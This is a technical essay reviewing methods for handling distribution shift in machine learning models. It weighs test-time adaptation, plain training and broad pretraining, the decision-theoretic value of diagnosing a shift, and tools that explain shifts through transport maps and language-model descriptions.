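1. For each internal feature, calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch, and use them in place of the source values to standardise the feature: (feature − μ)/σ.
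2. Multiply the result by a number γ and add a number β, as the original network does.
3. Make predictions and calculate their average entropy. If the network gives class c the probability p_c, the entropy of a prediction is H = −Σ p_c log p_c.
4. Adjust γ and β slightly so as to lower the entropy, then move on to the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 50%, and 0.33 for one of 90% and 10%. Tent lowers entropy, which makes the network more confident, and changes less than 1% of the network's parameters. The method assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct, which Wang and colleagues found to be true of corrupted images.

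Tent's results are among the best evidence for acting without a diagnosis. On a standard collection of small photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, Tent reduced the average error at the highest level of damage from 40.8% to 14.3% without any information about which kind had occurred. Its first step alone reduced the error to 17.3%. Tent also helped a network trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits, reducing its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, most of its predictions were wrong from the start, which made confidence a poor guide, and Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

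Tent can also make a good model fail when the proportions of the classes change. Suppose a network relies on one feature, which is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and 20% of source patients are sick. The feature has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so standardising it gives 2 for the sick and −0.5 for the healthy, and the network predicts illness above a cut-off of 0.75. In the target, 80% of patients are sick, so the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is still 0.4. The first step of Tent standardises the feature with the target's mean and standard deviation, which gives 0.5 for the sick and −2 for the healthy. Both values are below the cut-off, so the network classifies every patient as healthy and is wrong about 80% of them. Without Tent, it would have made no mistakes.

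Lowering the entropy can make matters worse, because it strengthens whichever class the network already predicts most. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes how this happens when a network marks out an object in an image. If most pixels belong to the background, they dominate the adjustment and pull the object's pixels in the same direction, and the network may end up assigning every pixel to one class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which balancing the influence of the predicted classes prevented this. But the correction depends on an estimate of how often the network predicts each class, and the paper acknowledges that a shift towards very unequal classes may make this estimate unreliable.

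Recent evaluations on natural shifts have had mixed results. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) found improvements of up to 11%, but the best method depended on the data. Entropy methods did best on clean target images, feature alignment did best on noisy ones, and a method that adjusts a typical example of each class did best when the source and target were far apart. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models pretrained on recordings of brain activity and found that adapting them often made them perform worse. Methods that adjust the network by gradient steps, such as Tent, were the most likely to do harm. Benchmarks in this field still rely mainly on artificially damaged images, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*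 (2026), so the early successes may be weak evidence of how well adaptation handles shifts between hospitals or years.

### Plain training and broad pretraining

An engineer might also ignore the shift and train the best general model available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) strongly supports this strategy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare plain training with eight methods designed to cope with shifts, on seven collections of images. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. Plain training was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the best specialised method 67.2%. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, but often against weaker versions of plain training.

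One of the seven collections, a coloured version of handwritten digits in which the relation between images and labels changes from one domain to another, gave a different result under some conditions. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings with source data, plain training scored 52.0% and invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain, scored 51.8%. When they used labelled target data instead, plain training scored 58.5% and invariant risk minimization scored 70.2%. The method whose assumption suited the shift did much better, but finding the right settings required labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind all such methods, including plain training, "untestable" in advance.

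Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a pattern that helps to explain why plain training does so well. They evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on pairs of source and target datasets. For many pairs, the accuracies lay almost exactly on a line once the axes were rescaled, so models that were better on the source were also better on the target. The line explained 98% of the variation for satellite images from later years and over 99% for a newly collected version of a standard photograph test. Target accuracy was usually lower than source accuracy, but a better model raised it, and building one doesn't require knowing anything about the shift.

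The pattern has exceptions. In a collection of tissue images, models were tested on recognising tumours at a hospital that stains and photographs its samples differently from the source. Models that were right 95% of the time on the source ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new hospital. An engineer choosing among them by source accuracy could have picked any of them. Pretraining on a large collection of everyday photographs did not make the relation between source accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital more reliable.

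Researchers have since placed similar hopes in much broader pretraining. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the outcomes of other rows without retraining. Researchers hope that what it learns from so many relations between inputs and outcomes will carry over to a shifted table. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper on the model of that name, reports that it sometimes beats methods designed for covariate shift. But *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found the same model less accurate than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, under both covariate shift and Y|X shift.

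Newer models still do worse on shifted data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, gave nine of them labelled source rows and tested them on shifted data about loans, voting and lead in children's blood. AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift. Models that did better on the source generally did better on the target, as in Miller and colleagues' experiments, but they weren't especially resistant to the shift. Accuracy loss ranged from negligible to catastrophic across the 14 datasets in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026).

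Verma and colleagues obtained much better results by giving such models fresh labels. On nine data streams, a model that simply kept the newest labelled rows was right 86.9% of the time on average, compared with 79.1% for the adaptive random forest, but it took about 167 milliseconds per prediction instead of 6. More elaborate rules for choosing which rows to keep added almost nothing, except on one stream when outcomes arrived late. The rows did have to be recent. When the researchers refreshed another model's rows after every 1,000 cases instead of after each one, its accuracy on a stream of smart-meter data fell from 90.6% to 71.0%. Loza and colleagues' models had only source rows to learn from, which probably explains much of why they did worse. Broad pretraining seems to help a model learn a new relation quickly, but the model still needs new labels to learn it.

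### Testing the candidates

Every method above fails when its assumption about the shift is false. Supporters of acting without knowing the cause can reply that engineers can detect this without a diagnosis, by applying several methods, testing the resulting models on labelled target cases and keeping the best. If robust optimization used the wrong set of distributions, or Tent adapted wrongly to a change in class balance, the resulting model will make more errors than the others. Testing may take far fewer labels than retraining. If two models disagree on 16% of cases and one has an error rate eight percentage points lower, engineers can estimate the gap from 200 labelled cases with a standard error of about three points.

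If the target keeps changing, the engineer must also decide how many past cases to include in the test. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) offers a method for choosing this number that allows the distribution to change by any amount in any period. To compare two models, the method calculates the difference between their losses on each recent case and averages these differences over windows of various lengths. A longer window gives a more precise average but may include outdated cases. The method estimates how outdated a window is by checking whether its average differs from those of shorter windows by more than chance would explain, and it picks the window that best balances precision against outdatedness. If there are more than two models, it compares them in a knockout tournament. Han, Huang and Wang prove that the selection is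 close to the best possible, although the method never estimates what changed or why.

This reply works well when reliable outcomes are available. Test-time adaptation is meant for situations where they aren't, and choosing a method and settings is hard there. *On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that no existing method handled all common kinds of shift, even when tuned with the correct answers. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński, 2024) compared ways of choosing settings without target labels. Most worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only consistently good results came from using some supervision, such as a few labelled target cases.

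The test also depends on the labels being correct. If the clinic's software is losing positive results, the model that has learned to underestimate pneumonia will do better in the comparison. The engineer can also compare only options that someone has thought of. For example, with 200 carefully diagnosed patients, the clinic with the faulty form could show that its retrained model beats the old one, and it would keep using the form.

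## The case for diagnosing only as far as the decision requires

Knowing the cause of a shift may lead an engineer to a repair that nobody would otherwise have tested, but it doesn't settle which response is best. The shop that has lost younger customers to a competitor's sale, for example, still has to decide whether to retrain its model now, wait for the sale to end or pay for new labels. The answer depends on how long the sale will last, what each option costs and how much harm the old model does in the meantime. This suggests a view between the other two, that engineers should investigate a shift only as far as the findings could change what they do.

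In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) found that detecting a shift was not enough to correct for it. A controller that had learned to make a simulated figure walk, using only images, became unreliable when Zhao made the figure's torso three or five times heavier. A second neural network could detect that conditions were no longer normal, but its output didn't indicate which movement to change, in which direction or by how much. Penalizing unfamiliar plans, retraining the controller and adding one general correction either failed to help or made the figure walk worse at its normal weight. Zhao had more success with separate corrections for particular shifts, each learned from better and worse attempts under the new conditions and added to the controller's usual action.

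### A framework that links diagnosis to action

Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, criticize both sides of the debate. They call the responses of reason-agnostic methods "shots in the dark", but they also object that earlier work on understanding shifts, and on attributing a fall in performance to its sources, proposes no actions. Their own framework has four stages:

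1. Monitoring turns the data received so far into a number between 0 and 1, which indicates how likely it is that the model has degraded.
2. Diagnosis combines the data with any background knowledge and produces ζ, a set of probabilities over a finite list of possible reasons. The probability of reason z is ζ(z).
3. Adaptation follows a policy π(a|ζ), which gives the probability of proposing each action a when the diagnosis is ζ.
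4. Testing estimates how well the model would perform after each proposed action, and the system carries out the best one.

The goal is to find the action with the lowest expected loss on the target:

a* = argmin over a of E[ℓ(f_a(X), Y)]

where f_a is the model after action a. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a model that predicts diabetes has become less accurate. The diagnosis gives a probability of 95% to poor data quality, 3% to a Y|X shift and 2% to overfitting. The policy proposes two actions: removing impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retraining, or adding terms that let the inputs interact. The first does better on new data, so the system adopts it.

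Scheduled retraining also fits this framework, as a policy whose proposed action is the same for every ζ. Diagnosis is useful for producing a good shortlist of actions, because there are usually too many to test, or too few reliable outcomes to test them on.

### Does the best diagnosis have to be certain?

Rauba and colleagues judge a diagnosis by its consequences. If R(a) is the expected loss on the target after action a, the optimal diagnosis is

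ζ* = argmin over ζ of E[R(a)], where a is drawn from π(a|ζ)

Under this definition, the best diagnosis can be false. Suppose a data feed breaks and its supplier will fix it within the hour. If the team always switches the model off for a day when it diagnoses a data fault, but waits when it diagnoses a public holiday, then "public holiday" may be the better diagnosis even though it is false. A team with a better policy for data faults wouldn't need the false diagnosis, so the optimal diagnosis depends partly on how the team responds to it.

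Rauba and colleagues then prove that the optimal diagnosis has zero entropy, which means that it gives a probability of 100% to a single reason. They assume that the system first draws a reason z at random according to ζ, and then draws an action from the policy for that reason. If L(z) is the average loss from the actions it takes when it is certain of z, the expected loss is

E[R(a)] = Σ ζ(z) L(z)

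This is linear in ζ. It is a weighted average of the values L(z), and a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. The system therefore does best by putting all the weight on the reason with the smallest L(z). (If two reasons tie for the smallest value, dividing the weight between them is just as good, so strictly the proof shows that some optimal diagnosis has zero entropy.)

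The proof is sound, but it doesn't follow that an engineer should aim for certainty. R(a) is the loss that action a would actually produce, so anyone who could solve this minimization would already know how every action turns out. An engineer who doesn't know this needs probabilities that match the evidence. Low entropy doesn't show that a diagnosis is good either, because a diagnosis that assigns 100% probability to the wrong reason also has zero entropy. Rauba and colleagues nevertheless propose entropy as a proxy for diagnostic quality. In their system, a language model makes the diagnosis, and its instructions include "Avoid being uncertain" and a request to be correct.

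The assumption behind the proof also rules out hedging, which means taking actions that are sensible because the cause is unknown. Under this assumption, a system that is unsure of the cause can take an action only if it would sometimes take that action when certain of one of the possible causes.

### What a diagnosis is worth

Suppose a grocery-delivery company's model of which items are in stock has become less accurate. The company thinks there is a 60% chance of a data fault in the feed of shoppers' reports and a 40% chance that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It has three options, with costs in thousands of dollars that include both the work and the harm from bad predictions:

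- Retraining on recent reports costs 5 if the relation has changed. It costs 30 if the feed is faulty, because the new model learns from false reports.
- Repairing the feed costs 4 if it is faulty. If it isn't, the cost is 25, because engineers search for a fault that doesn't exist while the model keeps making mistakes.
- Buying labels first means paying staff to check shelves by hand and fitting the model to what they find. This costs 10 in either case.

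| Response | Cost if the feed is faulty (60%) | Cost if the relation has changed (40%) | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Repair the feed | 4 | 25 | 12.4 |
| Buy labels first | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Buying labels has the lowest expected cost, although it is the wrong choice for a company that knows the cause, whichever cause it is.

A company that followed the procedure in Rauba and colleagues' proof would do much worse. It would draw a cause at random, repairing the feed if it drew "faulty feed" (60% probability) and retraining if it drew "changed relation" (40%). Its expected cost would be 0.6 × 12.4 + 0.4 × 20 = 15.44. It could reduce this to 12.4 by pretending to be certain of a fault, even though it believes the probability is only 60%. It could not reach 10, because it would never buy labels.

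If the company knew the cause, it would repair a faulty feed for 4 or retrain for 5, which gives an expected cost of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. A perfect diagnosis therefore saves 10 − 4.4 = 5.6, and the company shouldn't pay more than that for one. In general, if C(a, z) is the cost of action a when the cause is z, and p(z) is the probability of that cause, a perfect diagnosis is worth

min over a of Σ p(z) C(a, z) − Σ p(z) [min over a of C(a, z)]

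The first term is the expected cost of the best single action, and the second is the expected cost of choosing the best action for each cause. If one action is best under every cause, the two terms are equal and the diagnosis is worth nothing. This would happen if the shelf checks cost 3 instead of 10. A good hedge, such as buying labels, makes a diagnosis less valuable. If the company couldn't buy labels, a perfect diagnosis would be worth 12.4 − 4.4 = 8.

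The company can benefit from investigating the cause without becoming certain of it. If p is the probability that the feed is faulty, the expected cost is 5 + 25p for retraining and 25 − 21p for repairing the feed. Retraining is best when p is below 20%, repairing is best when it is above about 71%, and buying labels is best in between. If p starts at 60%, evidence that raises it to 70% leaves buying labels as the best choice, but evidence that raises it to 90% makes repair the best choice and cuts the expected cost to 6.1.

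Most diagnostic checks make mistakes, and their value falls quickly as they become less accurate. Suppose a check identifies the true cause 90% of the time, whichever cause it is. The company would repair the feed if the check indicated a fault and retrain if it indicated a changed relation. The expected cost would be 0.54 × 4 + 0.04 × 25 + 0.06 × 30 + 0.36 × 5 = 6.76, so the check is worth 3.24. A check that is right 70% of the time is worth only 0.72. A check that is right 60% of the time carries some information but is worth nothing, because the company would buy labels whatever the result.

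One objection is that engineers rarely have numbers like these. Rauba and colleagues concede that the possible reasons are often hard to list and that well-calibrated probabilities for them are hard to get. The calculation above also doesn't cover cases where the feed is faulty and the relation has changed too, or where something else has happened. A rough estimate of p can still help, because the company only needs to know whether p is above 71%, below 20% or in between.

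### Choosing an action from probabilities

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, describe an automated controller that weighs actions against probabilities in much the same way. It maintains a probability for each of four states: no shift, a covariate shift, a Y|X shift or a shift confined to a subgroup. It updates these by Bayes' rule from three signals:

- how far the network's internal features have moved from their usual distribution
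- how much less certain its predictions have become
- how well its confidence matches its accuracy, where labels are available

The controller averages each action's expected benefit over the four states and takes the action with the highest average. The options include recalibrating, adapting the model, requesting labels, reverting and retraining. The controller has a fixed budget for labels and must wait a minimum period before retraining or reverting again. Because it averages over the states instead of sampling one, it can choose an action that hedges between them.

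A separate part of the controller checks whether the model is safe to use, which doesn't require a diagnosis. It obtains labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the current error rate by adding a margin for sampling error to the sample's error rate. With 5 errors in 100 sampled predictions and a margin of ten percentage points, for example, the upper limit is 15%. If users can tolerate only 12%, the controller stops relying on the model's predictions, hands cases to people and prepares a stronger response. More labels would shrink the margin and might show that the model is fine. Lamaakal and colleagues prove that the limit holds at every step with a chosen probability, provided that the sampling is random and the labels are correct.

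The probabilities are a weaker part of the design. The four states are mostly kinds of shift, and none is a data fault, so the controller can't represent the possibility that the feed needs repair. Averaging over the states protects only against uncertainty about which of the four applies. The controller also learns what each state looks like from artificial shifts, which may not resemble real ones.

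### When an update is worth its cost

The objective in Rauba and colleagues' framework counts only prediction errors, so a system that strictly optimized it would retrain for a tiny gain, however much retraining cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also criticizes methods that retrain whenever they detect a large shift. These methods are designed to maximize performance, but the best schedule also depends on what retraining and mistakes cost and how the model will perform in future.

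Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl (2015), in *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation*, treat each update as an investment. They describe a chemical plant with sensors that may send a reading every second. A model that learned from every reading would update itself about 30 million times a year, although the changes that call for an update, such as a new supplier or a replacement sensor, may happen only about once a year. They divide the cost of updating into four parts: computing, predictions that arrive late or not at all during an update, labels, and sending data to the computer that trains the model. To measure the benefit, they keep the old model running beside the new one until the next update and compare their losses. The return on the update is then

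return = reduction in loss / cost of updating

They tested this on eight months of data from a chemical reactor, using a model that predicts how active the catalyst still is. Updating the model after every observation gave the lowest error, but updating it after every 54 observations gave the highest return. The return calculation counted computing costs and set the other three costs to zero.

A ratio of benefit to cost can also favour cheap updates that achieve little. An update that costs $1 and saves $10 has a higher ratio than one that costs $20 and saves $100, but its net saving is $9 rather than $80. If only one update is possible and the benefits can be measured in dollars, the difference between benefit and cost is a better guide than the ratio.

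Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, uses the difference. If retraining costs c and would prevent a loss of B when there has been a shift, it is worthwhile when

P(shift) > c/B

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day, so an engineer who is sure of a shift should retrain if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. If it would stay outdated for ten days, B is $5,000 and a 20% probability of a shift is enough to justify retraining. At three days, B is $1,500 and the probability must be above 67%. An engineer can therefore benefit from a diagnosis simply by learning how long a shift is likely to last.

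Katz recommends doubling and halving each cost to see whether the decision changes, since this shows which costs are worth measuring better. If buying labels cost 20 instead of 10, the grocery company should repair the feed. Repairing would also be best, with an expected cost of 7.4, if a needless search for a fault cost 12.5 instead of 25. If the cost of a needless search doubled, buying labels would still be best. The company might learn more by spending an hour checking these estimates than by spending it looking for the cause.

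Katz's formula assumes that retraining repairs the damage from any shift. It doesn't in the case of the faulty feed, where retraining is the most expensive response. The probability of a shift is therefore enough to decide when to retrain only if retraining is the right kind of response.

### When a response is unavailable, too slow or harmful to others

A team that knows the cause of a shift may still be unable to act on it. Rauba and colleagues' system sometimes suggested adding new inputs to account for the seasons, but their experiments often offered no way to add them. A hospital may likewise learn that its patients differ in a way nobody recorded and be unable to recover the information.

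*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a nearly perfect diagnosis that was of little use. The paper compares policies on 13 data streams, where each policy can carry on, retrain, alert a person or revert to the previous model. The paper's own cautious policy retrains only if it has detected a shift, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. The new model must then pass two trials before it replaces the old one.

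One stream had permanently corrupted inputs. The policy's quality check flagged 99.9% of the corrupted cases and raised no false alarms, but the policy did about as well as never retraining and made roughly 22,800 fewer correct predictions than a simple policy that retrained whenever it detected a shift. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the gap to smaller training sets and a type of model that handled one of the inputs badly. Recognizing the corruption was a reason to hold back, but none of the four available actions could have repaired the feed.

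The best policy also depended on how many wrong predictions one retraining counted as. When it counted as one, one of the two simple retraining policies, retraining on a schedule or at every detected shift, scored best on every stream. When it counted as more, the cautious policy beat both of them, and never retraining, on four of the 13 streams, but only within a certain range. On forest cover data, that range was about 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. Below the range, the precautions hurt the score more than avoiding retraining helped it. Above it, even the cautious policy retrained too often, and never retraining scored better.

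A response can also arrive too late. With Sadeghian and colleagues' settings, the cautious policy needed about 6,390 cases after a shift to receive the delayed labels, retrain and complete both trials. In one stream, the relation between inputs and outcomes reversed every 2,253 cases, so it would have reversed again before the new model was ready, and the cautious policy did slightly worse than never retraining.

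Finally, a response that helps the people affected by a shift may harm others who use the same model. Suppose two hospitals share a model, and new monitors at the smaller one raise its error rate to 30%. Retraining on data from both hospitals lowers this to 20% but raises the larger hospital's error rate from 10% to 14%. If the smaller hospital sees 200 patients a day and the larger one 800, retraining prevents 20 errors each day and causes 32. Giving the smaller hospital its own model would avoid the conflict, but someone would have to maintain a second model. If the hospitals know about the monitors, they could also calibrate them, which could help the smaller hospital without changing any predictions at the larger one.

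## Does a description of the change reveal its cause?

If the smaller hospital doesn't know that new monitors raised its error rate, it could start by comparing its recent readings with older ones. This takes little effort because it doesn't require outcome data, and researchers have built tools that summarize the differences for a person to read.

### Explaining a shift as a movement

Kulinski and Inouye's maps are the most developed version of this idea. The map that fits best might send every source point in a different direction, which no operator could make sense of, so they search only a set Ω of simple maps. A simple map usually can't reproduce the target exactly. They therefore look for the map T in Ω that minimizes

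average of ‖T(x) − x‖² + λ D(T(source), target)

The first term penalizes moving points far. D measures the remaining mismatch by the squared Wasserstein distance, the smallest average squared distance the points of one dataset must move to turn it into the other. The number λ sets the weight of mismatch relative to movement.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a blood pressure of 120 and half have 160, and after a shift the readings are 120 and 180. If Ω contains only maps that add the same amount to every reading, the best amount is 5 when λ = 1. As λ grows, the best amount approaches 10, the difference between the average readings before and after the shift.

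Kulinski and Inouye propose two richer kinds of map:

- A k-sparse map changes at most k features. The algorithm picks the k features whose averages differ most between the source and the target.
- A k-cluster map moves k groups of points, each by its own fixed amount. The algorithm pairs source points with target points so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, sorts the pairs into clusters, and moves each cluster by the difference between its source and target averages.

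A larger k gives a closer match but a more complicated explanation. To help the operator choose k, Kulinski and Inouye calculate what share of the original distance the map removes:

PercentExplained = 1 − D(T(source), target) / D(source, target)

In the blood pressure example, D(source, target) is ½ × 0² + ½ × 20² = 200. Adding 10 to every reading gives 130 and 170, each 10 away from its target value. The remaining distance is 100, so this map explains 50% of the shift. A map with two clusters, which adds 0 to the lower readings and 20 to the higher ones, explains 100%.

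Scores on real data can be much lower. Kulinski and Inouye compared online comments about women with those about men, using the roughly 30,000 different words in them as features. A map that changed three words (adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman") explained 10.8% of the difference, and one that changed ten words explained 16.8%.

PercentExplained measures how far the data moved, not how much harm the shift did. It also depends on units, so recording height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies height's contribution to the squared distance by 10,000. The k-sparse algorithm selects features by their averages, so it can miss a monitor whose readings have become noisier but have the same average.

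*Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable* (Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon, 2025) addresses this last problem by dividing the whole distance among the features, so that a change in spread counts too. The paper tests the method on sensor records where the true movement of each feature was known. In one dataset, with readings six hours apart, the method's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the true movements (1 would be a perfect match in proportions), while comparing averages gave 0.54. On electricity data, however, the standard version did slightly worse than treating all features as equally important.

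### A census and a set of tissue images

Kulinski and Inouye's main tabular experiment uses the 1994 United States census, with men as the source and women as the target. The features are age, years of education and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Comparing averages shows that the share of high earners is about 20 percentage points lower among women. A map with four clusters gives more detail. In the cluster of middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, nearly 100% of the men are high earners, compared with only 38% of the women they map to. Kulinski and Inouye conclude that the income gap is largest in this group and that a social programme could focus on it.

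I don't think the map supports this conclusion. The algorithm used income to form the clusters, and far fewer of the women are high earners. Some high-earning men therefore had to map to lower-earning women, so a cluster made up almost entirely of high-earning men was bound to show a large fall in income. Comparing men and women of the same age and education would show where the gap is largest.

For images, a list of changed pixels would be useless, so Kulinski and Inouye show the operator examples instead. They used more than 400,000 small images of tissue from five hospitals and trained a neural network to redraw an image from one hospital in the style of another. Comparing the same tissue in several styles makes it clear that each hospital has a characteristic level of staining, which is harder to tell from unpaired images. They suggest varying the colours during training to help a model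 work better on images from a new hospital, but they don't report testing this.

The redrawn images can also mislead. On photographs of celebrities, a similar network turned blond hair brown but couldn't make people with a fringe bald. An operator who relied on its pictures could miss a large change in content, with no warning.

### Keeping groups intact

Stein, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, used census data to map low earners to high earners. A cluster map explained 87% of the difference between the two groups, but partly by turning a mostly male cluster into a mostly female one. It changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low earners. Among women alone, it explained only 73.6% of the difference.

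Their correction calculates PercentExplained separately for each group, comparing women with women and men with men, and looks for the map with the highest score in its worst group:

maximize over T: min over groups g of PercentExplained(T, g)

The general version also gives some weight to the fit over all the data. In the census example, the new map explained 81.8% of the difference among women and 86.6% overall, so it lost very little overall fit. The table shows the results of Stein and colleagues' larger experiments, before and after the correction. A change is feasible if it leaves a case in its original group.

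| Data | Explained overall | Explained in worst group | Feasible changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census incomes | 24.9% → 24.3% | 6.1% → 21.9% | 84.7% → 100% |
| Breast tumours | 85.4% → 84.5% | 53.3% → 73.2% | 58.5% → 58.5% |
| Online comments | 12.7% → 6.2% | 3.9% → 6.2% | 57.5% → 61.8% |
| Photographs of mammals | 4.5% → 12.3% | −16.6% → −4.7% | 21.0% → 48.6% |

The correction helped the worst group in every case. For online comments, however, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs, and the correction halved the overall score. The negative scores for photographs mean that the map left one group further from the target than before. The corrected explanations were also less sensitive on average to small random changes in the source data, but their worst-case sensitivity was slightly higher on two of the four datasets.

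The correction is an improvement for some questions but not others. A policymaker should prefer the corrected map, because advising low earners to change sex is useless. But suppose a software update has swapped the codes for men and women in some records. The uncorrected map changes recorded sex, so it would help an engineer find the fault, which the correction would hide.

Both maps also describe the shift poorly when the mix of cases changes. If the share of women in a dataset rises but the men and women are otherwise the same as before, the uncorrected map matches some men to women. A map fitted only within each group shows no change.

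*What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) demonstrates a similar failure with six clusters of simulated points. When every cluster moved outwards and kept the same number of points, Kulinski and Inouye's method described the movement almost perfectly. When the numbers changed as well, the method had to split clusters to match them, and the resulting map was unintelligible. Babbar and colleagues instead choose a typical example from each cluster, then report how many points in each dataset are near it and how far away those points are. This distinguishes a change in the clusters' relative sizes from a movement of the clusters.

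### Descriptions in words

Other methods describe a difference in words. An early example, *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021), trains a network to recognize named properties of simple images, such as shape and size, and ranks the properties by how much they have changed. When the researchers changed the sizes, the method correctly ranked size first. They say such rankings help to infer the type of shift and decide what data to collect, but they tested only whether the method detected shifts and identified the right properties.

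Language models remove the need to choose the properties in advance. VisDiff (2024) writes captions for a sample of images from each collection and asks a language model to compare them. It can miss rare differences, because a type of image that makes up 5% of a collection appears only about five times in a sample of 100. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) compares all the images, using the internal features that a pretrained network computes for them. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts, and the system reports the concepts whose frequency differs most. It also picks out the ten most characteristic images from each collection and has a language model describe what distinguishes the two sets.

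To test this, Flora and colleagues built pairs of collections with a known difference, such as dog photographs that include some surfboards in one collection and some motorcycles in the other. They scored each description by how close its meaning was to the correct word, with 1 for an exact match. The concept method scored 0.55 on average and VisDiff 0.30, and combining the two branches raised the score to 0.68. In one pair, where the real difference was between horses and computers, the method returned "pasture". That is a reasonable description, since horses often stand in pastures, but an engineer who took it literally might collect more photographs of fields.

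A language model can also report differences that don't exist. To guard against this in text, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a second model check every document for the proposed property, and keeps a difference only if the counts differ by more than 1%. This rules out differences that are entirely made up, but in a few hundred documents a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

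*Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) uses language-model agents to interpret the output of drift detectors one feature at a time and compile a report. One agent can also trigger another to suggest improvements to the model. Such an agent could suggest a cause, because language models are trained on text about events like pandemics and software updates, but someone would still have to check the suggestion against evidence from outside the two datasets.

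### From how to why

Even a perfect match between the mapped source and the target doesn't show how individual cases changed. Suppose blood pressure readings were spread symmetrically around 120 and now have the same spread around 130. The map T(x) = x + 10 reproduces the new distribution exactly, but so does T(x) = 250 − x. The first moves a patient from 100 to 110, and the second moves the same patient to 150. Kulinski and Inouye prove that with several features there can be infinitely many such maps, because rotating a symmetric cloud of points by any angle doesn't change its distribution. They choose the map that moves points least, on grounds of simplicity. This is a sensible way to summarize the data, but the world may not have changed in the simplest way. And if the old and new readings come from different patients, the map doesn't describe a change in any patient.

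Even if we knew the right map, we still wouldn't know the cause, as with the company whose sales fell. If readings are 10 higher because the hospital bought cuffs that read too high, the hospital should subtract 10 from the new readings before the model uses them. If the hospital now admits sicker patients, subtracting 10 would make the model underestimate their risk. Kulinski and Inouye warn that people may mistake their explanations for causal ones, and they recommend further investigation before any decision.

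A description can still be good evidence about the cause if the operator knows how each cause would change the data. Faulty cuffs would probably raise all the readings by a similar amount, whereas sicker patients would probably change the shape of the distribution too. Suppose the hospital thinks the two causes are equally likely, and expects a uniform rise after 80% of cuff faults but only 10% of changes in patients. If it sees a uniform rise, it should put the probability of a cuff fault at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) = 89%. With costs like the grocery company's, that would be enough to justify a repair. But the hospital can't get the 80% and 10% by comparing the two datasets. They come from knowledge of cuffs and patients.

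### Do descriptions lead to better responses?

There is some evidence that a description can guide a repair without revealing the cause. Naumann and colleagues used their scores to find features that differ strongly between two collections of images, then removed those features before classifying the target images. Accuracy on the target rose across six kinds of pretrained network. The procedure was automatic, so the result shows that the scores contain useful information but not that people can use them. Removing a shifted feature could also lower accuracy if it is still one of the best predictors, as blood pressure might be for the sicker patients.

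Babbar and colleagues changed the data instead. They asked a language model yes-or-no questions about answers written by people and by ChatGPT, and found that 93% of ChatGPT's answers used formal language, compared with 23% of the human ones. When they had the ChatGPT answers rewritten informally, a simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 85% to 45%. However, only 10% of the rewritten answers were formal, a lower share than among the human answers, so a classifier trained on the rewritten answers might still have told them apart from the human ones. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences their methods find may be impossible to act on.

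The claim that explanations help operators is largely untested. No published study seems to have measured whether seeing an explanation of a shift led people to choose better responses, though the human-computer interaction literature may contain one. Kulinski and Inouye considered human evaluation out of scope because it is expensive and depends on the context, and Babbar and colleagues left it to future work. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) called much of the work on explaining drift "still very basic" and asked for user studies.

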